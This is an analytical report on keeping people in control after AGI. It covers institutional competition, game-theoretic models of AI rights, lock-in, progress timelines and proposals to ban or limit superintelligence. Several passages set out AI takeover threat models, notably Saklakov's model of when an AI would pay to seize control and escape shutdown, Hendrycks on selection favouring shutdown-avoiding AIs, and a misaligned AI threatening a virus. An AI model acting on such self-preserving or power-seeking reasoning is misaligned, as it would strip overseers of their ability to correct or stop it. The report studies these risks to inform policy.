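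Two speakers at the July 2025 workshop on post-AGI equilibria disagreed about this pressure. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented joint work with Allan Dafoe arguing that a society's institutions affect both how well its members live and how well it competes, so competition tends to select some institutions over others. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) records the talk's conclusion that a harmless-looking technology can make people worse off if it favours institutions that limit their welfare. Schaeffer, who was in the audience, could not tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong".

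Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, spoke next and used evolutionary game theory to argue against MacInnes. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, he found that equilibria that protect citizens' welfare can emerge under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. That would be encouraging if only the United States and China mattered, but less so if twenty states or companies had comparable AI.

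### Copying a rival's strategy

Competition would do little harm to human control if people could do whatever their rivals did. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano asks when this would be true. Suppose people with aligned AI hold 99 per cent of the world's resources and a misaligned AI holds 1 per cent. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned AI. If each group can copy that AI's strategy, each should do about as well as it does, so people should keep about 99 per cent of the influence.

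The name comes from a mathematical argument that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, since an extra mark never hurts.

People don't yet know what they want from the distant future, so Christiano's argument depends on their being able to gain flexible influence, which they can use later for whatever they decide. This is less demanding than it sounds, because people could begin by acquiring energy, computers and allies, just as an AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would. They would differ from the AI only in what they eventually used these for.

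Christiano lists ways the assumption could fail. The most obvious is that alignment is hard. If people can't get the most capable AI to work for them, they can't copy a rival that uses it. Another is that human bodies are fragile. A misaligned AI could threaten to release a deadly virus, and people would have no equivalent threat against software. People may also care less than an AI does about the distant future and spend more of their resources now. Christiano thinks this would give the AI a one-off advantage without changing the contest afterwards. In a later exchange with readers, he added that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

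In the same exchange, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, objected that an AI that defers to its users will also respect their mistakes. Users may fail to understand a subtle strategy, for example, and people can hardly copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that users need not choose the strategy. They could ask an AI to make them money and keep them in control of the company and its profits. This answers the worry about competitiveness, but users would have to trust the AI's claim that they were still in control.

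### Can good values compete?

In a July 2025 talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joseph Carlsmith says he expects biological humans to be the most efficient choice for hardly any job in the long run. But he separates labour from the values that direct it, and both from whatever those values protect. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work and the parents decide what it is for. AI could likewise do the earning and fighting while people supplied the goals. Carlsmith finds this picture "kind of alien", but uses it to ask whether good values would still be at a disadvantage.

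Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of alignment tax. The first is the extra work or delay needed to make AI pursue the intended goal at all, which may mean more research or a slower release. Better technical methods could remove it. The second comes from the goal itself. People who refuse to lie, or who keep land for humans to live on, are at a disadvantage even if their AI is perfectly aligned. Carlsmith considers this the cleanest way to explain why the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* is worrying even if researchers solve alignment.

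Carlsmith also separates two problems that people often confuse. One is competition that leaves everyone worse off. In a race to colonise space, for example, each side might use vast resources to travel slightly faster, though all would prefer to go slowly. An agreement would help everyone, and he is optimistic that better technology will make many such agreements possible.

An agreement is no use against a rival that wants the race for its own sake. Carlsmith's example is a "locust", whose only aim is to consume resources and grow as fast as possible. An AI that wants paperclips would accept a deal to stop wasting resources, because it could then make more paperclips. A locust would refuse, because it would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster.

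Rivals could also have less exotic advantages. They might be willing to cheat when others weren't, or have no fragile humans to protect. Their values might persuade people more easily. Some might do well because they never considered whether their actions were wrong.

A questioner pointed out that many of these handicaps could also hurt bad values. Carlsmith agreed that it was slightly unfair to pick the rival that suited his argument, since real competition may never produce a locust. He still thinks competition pushes in that direction, because anyone who comes to value power for its own sake has fewer reasons to spend it on anything else.

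Carlsmith's remedy is to stop locusts from arising or growing too powerful, perhaps by limiting reproduction, military power or expansion into space. This reminds him of Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. An authority that could suppress every dangerous competitor could also suppress any better way of living, and might become a tyranny. Carlsmith still thinks that the best futures require a good deal of constraint, at least on locusts.

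How much they require depends partly on how bad a world of locusts would be. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would be highly intelligent, and Carlsmith thinks it an open question whether consciousness comes with intelligence. It also depends on whether owners can defend what they have. One reader of the transcript thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that defence would be easier than attack in space, so he estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose only about a fifth of the future's value. He reasoned that things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach. People and AI systems that shared the Earth would not have that protection.

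### Selection without a villain

Competition could produce a destructive economy that nobody designed. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that automate their management one after another and trade more and more with each other, forming a "production web" that works too fast for anyone to regulate. It eventually uses up things that people need, such as farmland and drinking water. Shutting down one company would achieve little, because another would take over its business. Critch therefore wants researchers to study the competitive process as well as the individual systems in it.

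Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection, which are variation, a way for traits to carry over, and differences in how well the variants spread. Developers build many versions, base new ones on the successful ones and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects selfish systems, which are good at gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, to spread even if nobody wants them to.

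But selection can also favour what people like. Over thousands of years, most dogs became friendlier because people fed the friendly ones. Someone put a similar argument to Carlsmith, that markets reward AI systems for giving customers what they want. He replied that markets serve whoever has money, and if AI systems that wanted staples and paperclips had most of it, the market would efficiently supply those instead. So Hendrycks's argument is weak while people do most of the buying, and gets stronger as their share of the world's resources shrinks.

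### How fast a small disadvantage adds up

The speed of that shrinkage is easy to calculate. Suppose people steer 90 per cent of the world's resources, and AI systems that nobody steers hold the other 10 per cent. The odds are 9 to 1 in people's favour. If the part that people steer grows more slowly by *d* per year, the odds after *t* years are:

9 × *e*^(−*dt*)

They reach 1 to 1, so that people steer only half of all resources, when *t* = ln 9 / *d*.

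| Yearly disadvantage | People steer half after | People steer a tenth after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 2,200 years | 4,400 years |
| 2 percentage points | 110 years | 220 years |
| 20 percentage points | 11 years | 22 years |

People might suffer only relative disempowerment, in which the part of the world they steer keeps growing but becomes a smaller share of the whole. If that part grew by 8 per cent a year while the rest grew by 10 per cent, it would be more than 6,000 times its original size by the time it had shrunk to half of the total.

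Starting with a larger share helps surprisingly little. If people began with 99 per cent instead of 90, they would still fall to half after 230 years with a disadvantage of 2 points, or after 23 years with one of 20. Halving the disadvantage always doubles the time. A country that won the AI race by a wide margin would therefore only delay the decline if staying in charge then put its people at a permanent disadvantage.

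If a handicap were one-off, people's share of resources would fall once and then stop falling. For example, if people held 90 per cent of resources, spent a fifth of theirs on protecting human bodies against new weapons, and then grew the rest as fast as everyone else, their share would fall to about 88 per cent and stay there. So it matters whether Christiano is right that some human handicaps are one-off.

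The decline would also stop if there were nothing left to claim and owners could defend what they had. If that happened after 50 years at 2 points, people would still steer about 77 per cent and would keep it. Early speed would then matter a great deal, which is a locust's best argument for hurrying.

Otherwise people need a rule that holds back the faster part or shares its gains. Suppose the AI systems that nobody steers pay people a yearly tax on everything they own. People's share then settles at the tax rate divided by their disadvantage, *d*. If *d* is 2 percentage points, a tax of 1.8 per cent would keep their share at 90 per cent, and a tax of 1 per cent would let it fall to half. If *d* is 20 points, keeping 90 per cent would take a tax of 18 per cent. The tax could be hard to collect, because the AI systems might be smarter than the tax office.

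### Could people and AIs keep the peace?

The calculation assumes that the AI systems outgrow people without attacking them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask when either side would attack the other. They consider an AI with roughly human-level power and somewhat different goals from ours, which could win or lose a conflict. Under today's law, its owner may delete or retrain it at will, and the state would support the owner if the AI resisted. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first.

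The table gives their illustrative payoffs, with people's first in each pair.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. For people, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it, so much of what Aguirre calls meaningful human control would count as an attack.

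People and AI systems could promise not to attack each other, but no court could enforce the promise, because a successful attack would leave the victims unable to sue. Salib and Goldstein propose starting with smaller promises, by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it wished, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more from peace than it would have from attacking.

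There is some evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But both studies looked at trade between people, and neither side could have replaced the other's labour with copies of itself.

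Trade turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, in which peace and mutual attack are both equilibria. A side that keeps trading while the other attacks gets nothing. If *V* is what a side expects to gain from trading for as long as peace lasts, it should trade only if it thinks the chance that the other will trade is above 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

| Number of trades each side expects | Value of peace to each side | Confidence each side needs |
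|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

The 1,667 trades that in theory make peace worthwhile are therefore far too few for two sides that distrust each other. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help with this problem too, by showing AI systems that people intend to cooperate.

Impatience is a bigger problem than the paper allows. The paper's example leaves it out, with the comment that including it would generally mean more trades are needed. But if each trade is worth 0.06 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 5,000, no more than a single attack. The chance that trade will end has the same effect as impatience, so an AI that expects its owner to replace it next month has little reason to value a long trading relationship.

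The scheme also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might, even if AI is better at every job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant $300 to spend an hour on her taxes, though she could do them herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers. The argument fails if AI can do both jobs at once by copying itself using few resources, or if it needs the energy that keeps people alive.

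Rights also wouldn't restrain an AI that could defeat humanity at almost no risk to itself. A weaker AI might even use its earnings to become that powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make an AI's rights conditional on it not increasing its ability to harm people, but enforcing that condition would require someone to detect violations.

Peace does not guarantee that people steer, because it could hold while people's share of resources kept falling. In another of the paper's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could then expect 40 per cent from fighting and would accept any peace that gave it more. Suppose the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent. It now expects 72 per cent from a war and people expect 8, so both would prefer any peace that left people with between 8 and 28 per cent.

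### What rights and commitments could change

A formal analysis from January 2026 by Saklakov, *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, starts with the AI's fear of being switched off. In each period the AI earns a reward of 1 if it is still running, and it values the next period *γ* times as much as the present one. People shut it down with probability *p* per period. It can seize control at a cost of *C*, after which nobody can shut it down. Doing so benefits the AI if:

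*C* < *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

With *γ* at 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, the right-hand side is 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 periods of reward to be safe from shutdown. A less patient AI, with *γ* at 0.9, would give up fewer than 4 periods, even with a 10 per cent chance of shutdown. Saklakov concludes that peace can be an equilibrium only if the AI would lose by attacking.

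The model assumes that every attack succeeds, which makes peace look harder than it may be. If a failed attack led to shutdown, the patient AI would attack only if its chance of success were at least about 51 per cent, even if attacking had no other downside. Good security could therefore keep the peace with an AI whose goals were wrong, for as long as the security worked.

People could also promise to use the off switch less. Cutting the chance of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent reduces the amount the patient AI would sacrifice for control from 48.75 to about 8. At zero, it has no reason to attack. But the off switch is part of how people keep control, so they would be giving up some of the control they wanted peace to protect. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that the promise would be credible, since people might break it as AI became more capable.

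Saklakov points out that frightened people might strike first at an AI they wrongly suspected, even if the AI would lose by attacking them. To avoid this mistake, they would need evidence of the AI's incentives, but checking the incentives of a complex system is, in general, computationally intractable.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a much stronger commitment: giving AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights and the computing power they need to exist. It argues that if there were several such systems, this security would protect them from each other and stop any one from trying to dominate. But people could no longer retrain a system whose goals turned out to be wrong. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also favours taking AI's interests into account, but warns that people can't enforce an equilibrium once AGI surpasses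 them. They would then need other AI systems to enforce their rights, much as Assadi hopes AI systems will defend human property to protect their own.

### What the workshops proposed

At the July 2025 workshop, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he expected future beings to differ enormously in intelligence and power, and suggested that they aim for "healthy asymmetric" relationships like those between parents and children. Parents often care for children who have nothing to offer in trade, which Salib and Goldstein's scheme cannot explain. But parents' affection evolved, and developers would have to create it in AI.

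Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research company Transluce, proposed filling the internet with examples of AI acting on good values, so that later models would learn from them, much as children learn from fables. Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University warned that the same process could lock in a particular belief, because AI output influences what people write, which then influences AI.

Other speakers discussed how institutions could help. Beatrice Erkers of Existential Hope, a programme that promotes hopeful visions of the future, described two scenarios. In one, countries coordinate to limit AI that acts on its own and use AI mainly as a tool. In the other, they rely on decentralised technology. The first needs an agreement that everyone keeps, and the second leaves in place the competition that worries Carlsmith. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation considered how AI delegates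 and new ways of coordinating might help democracies cope.

David Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that no one had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". In his notes, he described the best plan so far as basically to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. He wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones.

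The second workshop took place in San Diego in December 2025. Some participants thought alignment would be fairly easy and wanted to solve the problems that would remain. Others thought it would be hard, and hoped that studying what happens after AGI would persuade people to halt its development altogether. Beren Millidge argued that many human values are less fragile than people assume, because other animals share them. If evolution has repeatedly produced care for the young, for example, competition may not always destroy it.

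Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which plans for AI's economic effects, stressed that a basic income for the whole world would be enormously expensive. A reader of one organiser's summary of the discussion objected that after superintelligence, 1 per cent of the AI companies might pay for a good life for everyone. The organiser accepted that the cost might be a small part of a much larger economy. But people would have to set up the scheme either before that economy existed to fund it, or afterwards, when those who needed the money might have little bargaining power.

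The same organiser wrote that nobody had good answers to how the world could be good for humans after AGI, though participants were beginning to agree on useful ways to approach the question. One attendee said detailed work on the economics and politics was lacking mostly because it was nobody's job to think about them.

For the third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026, the organisers invited Christiano to speak on "A typical, reasonably-good future" and Critch on "Schelling Goodness". The programme also included talks on how to pause AGI and on bargaining at a very large scale. *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* asks whether any equilibria "preserve non-competitive human values", much the same question the organisers started with ten months earlier.

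## Can planning for the time after AGI wait until the race is won?

David Duvenaud criticized the default plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold", but a reasonable person could defend the first half. If aligned AI will soon plan much better than people do, the winner of the race could ask it to design a good future. Everyone else could concentrate on alignment or on making sure that the right country wins.

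### The case for waiting

One reason to wait is that the future may be too uncertain to plan for. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue against waiting, but one of their thought experiments supports this concern. They imagine a century of intellectual progress squeezed into the decade from 1925 to 1935. A government that tried to prepare in 1925 would have foreseen very little of it. It could hardly have drafted rules for nuclear weapons, for example, because physicists had not yet discovered the neutron.

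MacAskill and Moorhouse also set out the main argument for leaving the planning to AI. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over, and plans for anything else will be useless. If it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems for us. Either way, alignment is the only problem that needs work beforehand. They accept this reasoning for some kinds of work. Searching for new drugs by hand, for instance, makes little difference once AI can search much faster.

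Planning also takes people away from other work. Suppose the future goes well only if developers solve alignment, which has probability *a*, and people handle everything else well, which has probability *b*. The chance of both is *a* × *b*. If *a* is 30 per cent and *b* is 80 per cent, raising *a* by one percentage point adds 0.8 points to that chance, while raising *b* by one point adds only 0.3. If *a* is 90 per cent and *b* is 30 per cent, raising *a* by one point adds 0.3 points and raising *b* by one point adds 0.9. People who think alignment is very hard therefore have good reason to work on little else. Those who expect it to be easy have more to gain from planning for what follows, unless aligned AI would also make *b* high.

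### What has to come first

Aligned AI might not make *b* high, because it might be aligned with only a few people. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that somebody could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country or an AI company. Later systems could be far wiser, but whoever had seized power would control those too, and would be unlikely to ask them how to give it up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before an AI takeover, because AI needs less ability to seize power when powerful people help it.

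Even the plan to ask AI what to do requires decisions beforehand. Developers must decide whether an AI adviser will help a politician with any selfish scheme or refuse, and whether it will flatter its users or challenge them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI instructed both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders. Somebody has to decide what it should do if an order might be unconstitutional, and how sure it must be before it refuses, because the AI will respond to such an order in some way even if nobody has decided.

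Officials also need to have access to the advice and be willing to take it. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best models available to the public. Politicians could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for their loyalty, so they might not listen to a superintelligent adviser either.

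People will also lose bargaining power if they wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine learning researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed certain lines. This threat gives researchers leverage only while companies need them. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of its research and development, so researchers who want to use this influence may not have long.

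### Agreeing before anyone has won

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree now that whoever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it, but a country that has already won no longer has this reason to share.

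A hypothetical example shows how the opportunity shrinks. Suppose each country values a share of the world at the square root of that share, so a quarter of the world is worth half as much as the whole. A country with a chance *p* of winning everything would then accept any guaranteed share larger than *p*².

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Smallest share the rival accepts | Left to bargain over |
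|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

Overconfidence can prevent a deal at any stage. If both countries think they have a 75 per cent chance of winning, each will demand a share of at least 56 per cent, and no division can satisfy them both.

Enforcement is a bigger difficulty, because a winner strong enough to dominate everyone could also break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such commitments are very hard to make credible, and suggest that AI could help. But AI that could enforce the treaty might arrive only once the winner was obvious. The two governments would therefore need some protection during the race, such as inspecting each other's systems or keeping the lead small.

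Treaties also take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed up negotiations much if governments still need time to trust one another. Once agreed, treaties can last for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

### How much time is there?

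In November 2026 OpenAI published some unusually direct evidence about the pace of AI progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the word or fragment that came next)

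According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the typical probability given to the right answer rose from 37 to 47 per cent. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores of around 0.70 to 0.68, and thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

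Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

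The jump could be a one-time catch-up. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The record fits this explanation well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this.

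A sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stressed that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's clearest example, which is that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. Models were therefore improving quickly during the years when the loss barely moved.

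METR also spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that the investigators found most informative.

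Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her explanation of how AI speeds up research also shows what could slow it down. Suppose that more computing power and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress. To double the total pace without adding computing power any faster, algorithms must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much labour, and a hundred times as much labour would make overall progress only five and a half times its original pace. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

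The acceleration may not be compounding. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, that the speed of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic perhaps did so later because it was later to train reasoning models on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on several measures but not on another, which gives models only five attempts at a problem and no outside tools.

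People who expected slow progress have a poor recent record, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In March 2025, Todd estimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and he also underestimated progress. Eighteen months is a short record, and forecasters could now overcorrect, but these results don't support a plan that relies on having decades.

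The case for preparing holds even if AI doesn't rapidly improve itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid technological change, such as a century's progress in a decade, once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers. They think this would happen even if AI companies stopped adding computing power and algorithms improved more slowly.

Fast AI progress makes some planning less useful and other planning more urgent. A detailed economic model that would take people three years to build is hardly worth starting if AI could build it within a year. But AI can't bring forward an election or quickly give officials years of experience, so work that depends on those has to start earlier if AGI is close.

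### How lock-in would work

Waiting would do less damage if people could always correct bad arrangements later. But Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could enable an institution to competently pursue the same goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

Institutions change today partly because the people in them change. Founders die, and their successors read the same words differently. Officials lose faith in the cause, and rebels or foreign armies overthrow governments. A constitution's text can outlive the judges who interpret it by centuries. An AI system could preserve the interpretation too, by applying the founders' values to cases they never imagined. Machines that reliably follow those values could then enforce its decisions.

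Keeping several digital copies of a system can also protect it from errors. Suppose a regime keeps five copies of the system that interprets its laws, and each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a year. Every year the regime compares them and restores any that disagree with the majority. Corruption would take over only if at least three copies were corrupted in the same year and agreed with one another. If copies fail independently, three or more would fail in the same year about once in 100,000 years. With 11 copies, a majority would fail in the same year about once in two billion years. But a flaw present in every copy from the beginning, such as a founder's mistake, would survive every comparison.

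Lock-in can happen without a dictator. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI systems that could enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if every party came to regret it. People might alter their minds, and their children's, so that they could never lose their religious beliefs. A world government with no competitors could keep its first constitution for an extremely long time. A company or country could also use a temporary lead to claim energy sites or resources in space that nobody could later take from it.

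All this requires someone who wants permanence and has no rival strong enough to prevent it. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*. Predictions about trillions of years do go far beyond any evidence. But an arrangement that lasted only 200 years would still govern everyone alive today for the rest of their lives.

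### Could early rules lock in mistakes?

The same reasoning can count against acting now. People understand AI less well in 2026 than they will later, and a rule written in ignorance might be as hard to remove as one written by a tyrant. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that early decisions about the internet, such as its basic protocols and an American law on liability for what users post, still shape it today. A treaty that gave every existing state a permanent veto over AI might seem fair when governments signed it but prevent necessary changes a century later.

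The best approach is to prefer rules that keep choices open. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or without wide approval. Such a ban would stop whoever reaches distant stars first from deciding who should own them, and would leave time to ask superintelligence for advice. A government could similarly require human approval for certain military orders and review the requirement every five years.

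Expiry dates are also risky, because a temporary rule may end just when one group has become strong enough to dictate the next. It would be safer to keep the existing rule until there is broad consent to renew or replace it. But this makes a bad rule harder to remove, and having no rule leaves the decision to whoever moves fastest, so no option completely avoids the danger of lock-in.

### Which decisions can wait?

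The table sorts some of these decisions by whether people would still be able to make them well after AGI.

| Decision | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **How to govern nanotechnology or tools that reshape people's preferences** | Mostly | They will probably arrive late, when AI can help, though a few experts should start now |
| **What humanity should ultimately aim for** | Yes | People can decide later if they have kept the power to choose |
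| **Whom an AI obeys when orders conflict with the law** | No | Developers set this each time they train a model |
| **Who may command the most capable systems, and who owns the computers they run on** | No | Whoever gains control early can block later changes |
| **What the winner of a race owes everyone else** | No | The winner has little reason to bargain afterwards |
| **Keeping officials able to understand and overrule AI** | No | Training takes years, and skills fade |
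| **What rights AI systems should have** | Disputed | Early rights could prevent cruelty and conflict, or make a takeover easier |
| **A constitution for a world government** | Disputed | It might prevent a race, or preserve its authors' errors |
| **How to share the wealth AI creates** | Disputed | The money doesn't exist yet, but people may have less bargaining power once it does |

A disputed decision can be easier to make if part of it is left for later. A country could pass a law now that gives every citizen a small stake in the companies building AI, and let later parliaments decide how large a basic income should be in 2040. On AI rights, MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work now is research into which rights would be desirable and under what conditions.

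The list of decisions that cannot wait is fairly short, and none of them requires a plan for all of civilisation. Uncertainty about the future is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears. The imaginary planners of 1925 could not have written rules for nuclear weapons, but they could have made it harder for one man to take over a government, which would have been useful in several countries within ten years.

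### As important as being first?

A task can be urgent without being as important as winning. We can compare their importance using the earlier worked example, in which racing was worth 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*). Here 0.6 is the winner's chance of keeping control, 0.7 is our side's chance of being first, and *v* is the value of a future our rival controls, on a scale from 0 for a future no human controls to 1 for one our side controls. The table shows how much the value of racing rises, in hundredths, when either chance improves by one percentage point.

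| Value of a future the rival controls | One more point of being first | One more point of keeping control |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

With these numbers, raising the chance of keeping human control by one percentage point is worth more than raising the chance of winning the race by the same amount, unless a rival's victory would be worse than losing human control. Someone who fears permanent tyranny as much as Aschenbrenner does could therefore prioritize winning the race over keeping control without being inconsistent.

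The table leaves out what each point costs. Governments know roughly how to gain a lead by spending on chips, power stations and better security. Nobody has shown how much a year of planning for the time after AGI improves the chance of keeping control, and some of that planning may achieve nothing. Forethought calls the neglect of these problems alarming, which is a reason to expect, though it doesn't prove, that the first efforts would improve that chance more than another billion dollars spent on data centres.

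The evidence supports the claim that a short list of early decisions should not be postponed. The claim that planning is as important as being first also requires a judgement about the rival and some evidence that planning works. But many of the early decisions take little away from the race. Deciding what an AI should do when a president gives it an unlawful order, for example, takes lawyers, engineers and some political courage but very little computing power, so even a government determined to win has no good reason to leave it until afterwards.

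## Which plans would keep people in control, and at what cost?

Several groups have published plans for keeping people in control of the future. Some would forbid superintelligence. Others would delay it, threaten anyone who rushed towards it, or try to keep power widely spread while AI improved. The plans differ greatly in how much speed and advantage they give up, and they also differ in which ways of losing control they protect against best.

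### Not building it

Anthony Aguirre thinks governments should keep AI as a tool and stop anyone from building AGI or superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the most dangerous systems combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under his plan, companies could still build systems that lack one of these, such as a self-driving car, which acts by itself but can only drive.

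The main limit Aguirre proposed in March 2025 is on computing power, which is easier to measure than intelligence. No AI output could draw on more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total, including those used in training, and no system could perform more than 10²⁰ a second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would use up the total in 116 days. No existing system had reached that total when he proposed the limits.

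Each government would enforce the limits at home, mainly through the few companies that supply advanced chips. New regulation takes time (the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect), so Aguirre would also use liability. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would be liable for the harm it caused, even if they had not been negligent, and executives could face criminal charges. A developer could escape the strictest rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

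These measures would make both an AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup less likely. They would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, since Aguirre expects even AI tools to replace much human work. The main drawback is delay. In a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, he accepts that cures for some diseases would arrive later, but argues that people could still build AGI once they knew how to do it safely.

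A fixed limit on computing power also gets weaker as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier AI improved at that rate, after five years a developer could do with 10²⁵ operations what had taken 10²⁷. Regulators would have to cut the limit a hundredfold to keep its original effect, and monitor much smaller computers.

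Other campaigners want an explicit ban. According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support the group's campaign to prohibit superintelligence. Scher and colleagues drafted MIRI's proposed treaty, which would also forbid research that makes violations harder to detect. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

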